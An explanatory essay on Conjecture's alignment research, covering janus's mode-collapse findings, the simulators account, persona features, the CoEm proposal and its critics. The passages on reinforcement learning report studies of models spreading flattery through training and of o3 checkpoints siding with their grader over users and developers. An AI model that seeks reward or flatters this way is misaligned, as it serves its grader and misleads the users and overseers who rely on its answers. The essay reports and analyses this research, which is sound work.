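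*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published by janus at Conjecture on 8 November 2022, described how further training changed this behaviour. It compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied continuations, but the tuned model nearly always answered that there was no one answer, giving many tokens a probability above 99%. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply, the tuned model often returned to the same closing sentence. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci had only a slight preference for 42.

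janus tested whether tuning had simply had the same effect as lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense before any variety came back. The tuned model's behaviour reminded janus more of a coherent agent with a goal than of a simulator.

The original title wrongly attributed these oddities to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to prefer. janus explained in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, although the company sold it as an InstructGPT model and the InstructGPT paper described RLHF. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. janus had discussed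 the oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

The correction matters for the theory because supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to predict text, only on a narrower selection. A model's outputs can therefore become less varied without any reward for their consequences, so the collapse is poor evidence that tuning had turned a simulator into an agent. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found stronger collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had more varied outputs than base models. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, since the highly rated outputs came mostly from earlier tuned models, and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those models.

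### Criticism and defence

Critics of Conjecture wrote in 2023 that most researchers working on language model alignment already thought along these lines, and that the more speculative parts of *Simulators* lacked rigorous argument or experiments. Conjecture had partly conceded the first point in its November retrospective, writing that it had put too much into the post and that researchers with their own intuitions about GPT had not found it helpful.

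A LessWrong reviewer thought the simulators account had done some harm by leading readers to conclude that language models could never exceed human performance, or that making them larger was safe because it would only yield more faithful simulations. The reviewer blamed the word "simulation", which suggests that the network works by modelling the writer's mind step by step. Some later work does take the word literally. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Marks (2024) built a mathematical model on the assumption that simulators internally represent possible states of real systems.

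Defenders replied that the thing being simulated is the text, and that the post makes no claim about how the network computes each token. The reviewer then asked what the account predicts, since on this reading AlphaZero, which plays games move by move, would be a simulator too. One answer was that AlphaZero does not imitate anyone. Given the opening of a Magnus Carlsen game, it would play the moves it rates highest, whether or not Carlsen would have chosen them. A good first guess at a base model's output comes from asking what kind of writer probably produced the text so far and what that writer would put next. This rule fails for tasks such as factoring and adds little to what the training objective already implies, but people who thought of GPT as an agent or an oracle were not using it.

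That is also the strongest argument for the post's influence. One reader who had worked with GPT models at first found it obvious, then noticed that it named a mistake they had often sensed in others but couldn't identify. Another had met several people whose specific errors the post had cleared up. janus later agreed that it mostly stated obvious things and thought its contribution was the vocabulary. These are personal reports, but a change in how newcomers reason is hard to measure any other way.

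### From simulacra to personas

The vocabulary spread quickly. In early 2023, Scott Alexander's popular account *janus simulators* described ChatGPT as a simulator that training had restricted to one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, brought a similar view to a scientific audience and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game picks an object at the start, but a model may pick none, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the model can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

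By 2025 researchers could look for characters inside networks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that became broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a narrow field. They used sparse autoencoders, a method Conjecture's interpretability team had helped to develop, to find a feature linked to toxic characters, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by changing that feature. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, identified a direction in activation space that tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant character. A similar direction already existed in base models. Conjecture had wanted to use interpretability to test its concepts in this way, and the results support the idea that tuning selects and reshapes characters the model has already learned by predicting text.

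### What reinforcement learning changes

The argument about steering holds up less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates text during training and its reward can depend on the whole result. A token can therefore earn credit for setting up a later success. This training is much closer to that of the GAN with the hidden hands than to GPT's, and janus had said in *Simulators* that reinforcement learning produces agents by default.

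A mild form of it still fits the account. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model's probabilities p₀. The ideal result for a reward r is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 1, as janus pointed out in the comments, this is like giving the base model one more piece of evidence about which text it is in. If graders prefer the earlier false answer, which had a base probability of 30%, to the true one by 0.01, its probability rises to 30.2% with β = 1 and to 99.99% with β = 0.001, a value janus attributed to an Anthropic paper. Real training stops well before this ideal, but the example shows how a weak penalty lets a tiny preference outweigh what the model learned about how people write.

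Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this spread with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and flattering answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training reweights answers by their success rate, the flattering share grows to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

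Seeking reward could be such a trait. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader likes it may simply assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single run without safety training, and trained them on synthetic documents to teach them that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

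There are theoretical reasons to expect this to generalize. A trick that works in only one environment earns no reward in the others, so more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* found this effect in a toy model, where reward-seeking could win out even when it was very rare at the start, although the rarer it was, the more variety it needed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examined how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" effects. So even on these accounts, the characters a model learns from prediction influence how reinforcement learning changes it.

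The simulators account predicted that a new prompt could replace one set of goals in a base model with another, while the network itself favoured none of them. If a model pursues its grader's approval under almost any prompt, the network and the character have the same goal, which meets janus's definition of an agent. A defender of the account could still describe such a model as playing a character who wants to please the grader, but if every behaviour counts as some character's behaviour, the account no longer predicts anything.

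## Why did Conjecture give up this agenda for cognitive emulation?

By November 2022 Conjecture had published its main work on polytopes and simulators and had run one cohort of Refine. In their retrospective of 23 November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) asked how much this work had lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe. They thought so little time was left that alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science, and they wanted results of the "woah, that really works" kind. By that standard, most of the company's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

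Conjecture judged all its work by this standard. Its work on polytopes had no practical use yet, the simulators post had not helped experienced researchers, Refine had produced no radically new agenda, and no other organization had publicly committed to a similar infohazard policy. Conjecture was proud of its software for running and studying large models, and of helping to bring two training programmes, SERI MATS and ARENA, to London, but it counted both only as means to an end.

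Few research groups would pass such a test after eight months, and the test fits badly with the reasoning behind the original agenda. Shimi had argued for many different approaches because research advances through ideas that turn out wrong in useful ways. Nearly all of those ideas would fail if judged by whether they already reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### What Conjecture thought had gone wrong

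Conjecture first blamed its way of working. It had spent months on single large projects, such as the polytope paper and the simulators post, when shorter ones would have produced evidence sooner. It had also polished its work too much, partly from fear of embarrassment and partly to impress funders. Senior staff had spent far more time than expected courting the established funders of alignment research, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to be easy for these funders to follow.

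The effort did not bring in enough money. Conjecture wrote that alignment funding was tight even before "recent events", probably meaning the collapse of FTX earlier that month. The head of FTX was one of Conjecture's backers. The company still favoured a portfolio of bets but could not pay for it, so it decided to concentrate on a single unifying agenda. It promised a post on how interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools would fit together.

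Conjecture moved its research to sprints of about two weeks. It said its interpretability team had learned more in the latest two months than in the six months before. It planned to publish faster and accept that some results would be "imperfect, sometimes even stupid". It was also setting up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs, to build demos and see which attracted users. It repeated its commitment not to build models beyond the state of the art for these demos. It also began to work on coordination between AI developers, which it had earlier dismissed as intractable.

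Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, was glad that Conjecture distinguished between shipping work it liked and making progress on alignment. He put its performance at the 88th percentile of his expectations. But he thought that selling products was "potentially the beginning of the end", since it might take three to five years to become profitable and the research would suffer meanwhile. He also thought Conjecture was too eager to keep everyone comfortable in its coordination efforts, when people needed to hear frank criticism. Neel Nanda disagreed about coordination because he thought frankness can destroy mutually beneficial cooperation. He agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the hard core of alignment, and he strongly supported publishing small, unpolished experiments.

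Another commenter, Alex Flint, questioned the sprints, writing that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done so by staring at the problem for a long time. The sprints suited interpretability, where a team can test an idea in days, and the work on singular vectors and sparse autoencoders followed within three weeks. They are much less suited to a problem like the disease without patients that Shimi described, because a researcher has no quick test to run.

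### The cognitive emulation proposal

In the retrospective, Conjecture explains why it narrowed its research, but not why it chose cognitive emulation, which it announced three months later as its new primary safety proposal. By then it saw the situation as urgent. A post in its list of articles, dated 18 February 2023, describes humans as losing the "end-game for AGI".

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, published on 25 February 2023, called the race to build ever more general and powerful AI intrinsically dangerous. The company wanted to build CoEms, systems whose abilities people could predict and limit. They would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

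A cognitive emulation (CoEm) would emulate the steps of human reasoning, not the neurons of a brain. It could run on neural networks, ordinary code or both, so long as its outputs matched what the reasoning would produce and nothing unaccounted for happened in the underlying system. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default and makes programmers mark any section where they switch the protection off, so that readers of the program know where unsafe uses could occur.

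In a CoEm, the marked sections would hold what Conjecture called Magic, meaning computation that works although nobody understands how. Most modern machine learning is Magic by this definition, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to record where it was used and why. It objected to uploading, which means copying a whole human brain into a computer, on the same grounds. People might trust an upload because they trust the copying process, but the upload itself would still be a black box.

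With less Magic, developers should be able to work out what a system can do before they use it. The known scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls as the model grows, but Conjecture objected that they do not predict which new abilities will appear. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. If a system can also go from harmless to dangerous without warning, its developers will find out too late.

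Conjecture wanted to limit CoEms to roughly human ability. Laws and institutions were built for people, on the tacit assumption that nobody is vastly more capable than a person. Conjecture therefore proposed a test that one should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves. It described a system that fails this test as "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

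The test is harder to pass than it looks, because a CoEm has to match both how well people perform and how they differ from each other. If two bank clerks check every payment, each misses 10% of frauds, and their mistakes are independent, then only 1% of frauds get past both. Two copies of one CoEm would miss the same 10%, even if each copy was as careful as a clerk.

The last element was human-like corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and new tasks. For example, speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number, and most workers will do many kinds of job for pay. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like reasoning, and thought it could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

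Conjecture meant for careful users to use CoEms to speed up research on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. It did not offer them as a complete solution to alignment or as protection against malicious users. Conjecture conceded that this was a slower route to AGI and gave an example from chess that counted against its approach. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was in some sense simpler than the older program Deep Blue and far stronger, though Deep Blue had needed much more work by hand. Conjecture withheld nearly all technical details because other developers were racing for powerful AI.

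### What survived from 2022

Conjecture did not compare the two agendas in the proposal, so the links between them are inferred. The effort to reduce Magic kept the purpose of interpretability but changed the method. The 2022 team tried to explain networks after training, whereas a CoEm's builders would choose parts they could understand from the start. Conjecture also kept its infohazard policy and reviewed the proposal under it before publication.

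Of the parts of the 2022 agenda, Shimi's epistemology may be the most closely linked to cognitive emulation. He expected a very powerful AI to break certain assumptions, including that a problem has limits one can estimate and that one can fail safely and try again. Conjecture now wanted to keep AI out of the range where such assumptions fail, so cognitive emulation can be read as turning the 2022 diagnosis into a design requirement. If a system really cannot exceed human ability, its developers can rely on both assumptions again.

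Conjecture dropped the portfolio and the central assumption of prosaic alignment. It still expected AGI to come soon from current methods, but it no longer planned to align the systems those methods produce. The simulators account seems to have had little place in the new plan. A language model that plays a careful human expert may give the expert's answers, but it still arrives at them through what Conjecture called "Magic", meaning internal computation that people don't understand.

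### Objections and replies

Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong mostly wanted to know how it would work. Garrett Baker asked for a concrete research path, since a plan can sound fine in principle but run into the usual alignment problems as soon as someone spells it out. Another reader called the proposal a list of desiderata. In March, three readers collected such questions in *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* (2023). They asked what the building blocks were, what would count as a CoEm experiment, and how understanding a system now would reveal its later abilities. They pointed out that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would still not know what that brain could do at thirty. Conjecture thanked them and promised answers within a couple of weeks, but critics said it had not addressed the main questions by June.

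Wei Dai disputed the premise that people know how to build safe systems out of humans. Companies were racing towards dangerous AI at the time, and Conjecture had given this race as its reason for secrecy. One reader replied that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times, so societies do learn. Conjecture defended the premise in a footnote, saying that humans are not inherently aligned but that people know far more about how humans fail. This is a reasonable claim about familiar institutions, but it is less reassuring about a CoEm, because some of what people know about human failure depends on the emotions and values that Conjecture wanted to leave out.

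A reader with a chess rating of about 1400 wrote that most of their skill was an opaque sense of which moves looked good, with a little looking ahead, and that AlphaZero seemed to play the same way. If so, a system could fit the chess slogan by being good at chess for human reasons and still be full of Magic, because Conjecture had classed human intuition as Magic. The proposal has no rule for choosing between imitating human reasoning and avoiding Magic when the two goals conflict.

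The most damaging objection concerned how CoEms would be used. One CoEm running at human speed would only do work that an employer could hire a person to do. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would do a million years of thinking in a year, and a reader doubted that such a collective would behave like any human organization. Conjecture needed something between these extremes that could "vastly" accelerate alignment research while staying within the range where human experience helps predict behavior. Conjecture did not specify how many copies, or what speed, would still count as human.

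Many readers thought other developers would build advanced AI first anyway. One compared the project to the hand-designed AI that deep learning had overtaken, and another estimated that it would need 10 to 15 years when dangerous systems were perhaps five years away. Someone replied that a rival project to sequence the human genome had started about seven years late with different technology and finished at roughly the same time. But that rival had the faster method, while Conjecture had conceded that its own was slower. The plan seems to need someone to hold the other developers back. Conjecture later campaigned for this, and in October 2023 it proposed an international consortium, MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI.

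Another complaint was that other labs could use Conjecture's interpretability tools and its vocabulary of simulators, while cognitive emulation would matter only if it succeeded spectacularly. One defender thought this was a good reason to try it, since most people neglect projects that will either fail or achieve a great deal.

### The critique of June 2023

Two anonymous writers published the harshest public assessment of the company in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They thought that all of Conjecture's public research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short paper that can be less novel than a full conference paper. They wrote that the posts on simulators and polytopes did not make their assumptions clear and offered little evidence, some of which seemed cherry-picked. They also found many of Conjecture's posts hard to follow, although Conjecture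 had criticized itself for polishing its work too much.

They also criticized Conjecture for growing to at least 22 people before it had a promising direction. They argued that a larger team would find it harder to change course and that the founders had little experience of running research organizations, and they advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff. They also reported that its attempt to raise a large round from investors close to effective altruism had mostly failed, which pushed it towards ordinary venture capital.

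This made the critics more worried about the for-profit structure. Venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and the founders held most of the votes. The critics thought its first product, the transcription service Verbalize, was no more powerful than free alternatives. If a later product succeeded, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model, and Conjecture would have to train stronger models itself or pay someone who did. They wanted an independent board to take voting control after some trigger, such as a certain valuation or signs that AGI was near.

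Conjecture called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak, which it said it had already admitted publicly, but objected that the critics were judging an outdated strategy and ignoring the current one. The critics replied that Conjecture had published too little about its current strategy for them to judge it. Conjecture also argued that they were wrong about where the race was coming from. It said OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone worried about racing should push for a ban. This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't address what Conjecture would do if its investors wanted a stronger model.

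In the comments, people disagreed about how to judge "hits-based" research, which accepts many failures for the sake of a rare large success. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, thought it was wrong to hold early failures against such a lab. He also rated Conjecture's output higher than the critics did, because its work on singular vectors and sparse coding had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked how funders could decide without looking at results, and said a lab's defenders should give their reasons for expecting a hit. Hobbhahn answered that one can judge the process, and he counted the move to faster sprints in Conjecture's favour. The critics replied that one has to include the cost of the failures, and that Redwood Research had done better with similar money.

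A small calculation shows how much both sides had right. Suppose a funder thinks a lab is equally likely to be strong, with a 10% chance of a major result from each project, or weak, with a 1% chance. After five projects without a major result, the probability that the lab is strong falls from 50% to 38%:

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.38

After twenty it is 13%. A handful of misses in the first year should therefore change a funder's mind only a little, as Hobbhahn argued. But the case for giving such a lab $10 million then has to rest on something other than its early results, and in June 2023 the obvious candidate was a plan whose details were secret.

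Meanwhile, the people behind the earlier work were leaving. According to the critics, the two researchers who wrote as janus left in late 2022, before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, and many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change of direction. Conjecture published another interpretability article, "Input Swap Graphs", in May 2023, but its list of articles, which runs to February 2024, includes no later interpretability work.

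### From cognitive emulation to cognitive software

None of the articles that Conjecture listed in the year after the proposal reports an experiment on a CoEm. For the company's second anniversary in February 2024, Leahy (2024) wrote that its staff had grown from 7 to 20. He described it as a professional company that had trained its own language models and advised politicians.

On 2 December 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out the next major plan, a roadmap for "cognitive software" in 2025 and beyond. They still expected AI on its current path to become able to replace all of humanity, and they wrote in the forum version, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, that people were unlikely to survive this. Conjecture had more modest work to show at that point. Over the next two weeks, it published tutorials for Tactics, its tool for writing AI software,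 which taught readers to build a text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* shows how the idea had changed in practice. Developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly as components, and combine them into "reliable AI macros" that automate work, then build on these to handle harder workflows. This is a recognizable version of the 2023 plan, since a person can inspect the order of the steps and see where the Magic is. But each call to a language model is still Magic, and a readable workflow doesn't limit what the model inside it can do. Only giving the model a narrow job does that, and this is a much weaker safeguard than understanding the model.

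In June 2026 Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still presented cognitive emulation as the company's alternative to scaling. The company offered to turn human experts' workflows into reusable AI pipelines, and its only job listing was an open call for "unusual talent". Built In, a site that profiles technology employers, lists 17 employees at Conjecture and describes it as selling its AI to large companies. Conjecture has published no demonstration of a system that passes its own test of replacing a human with a CoEm.
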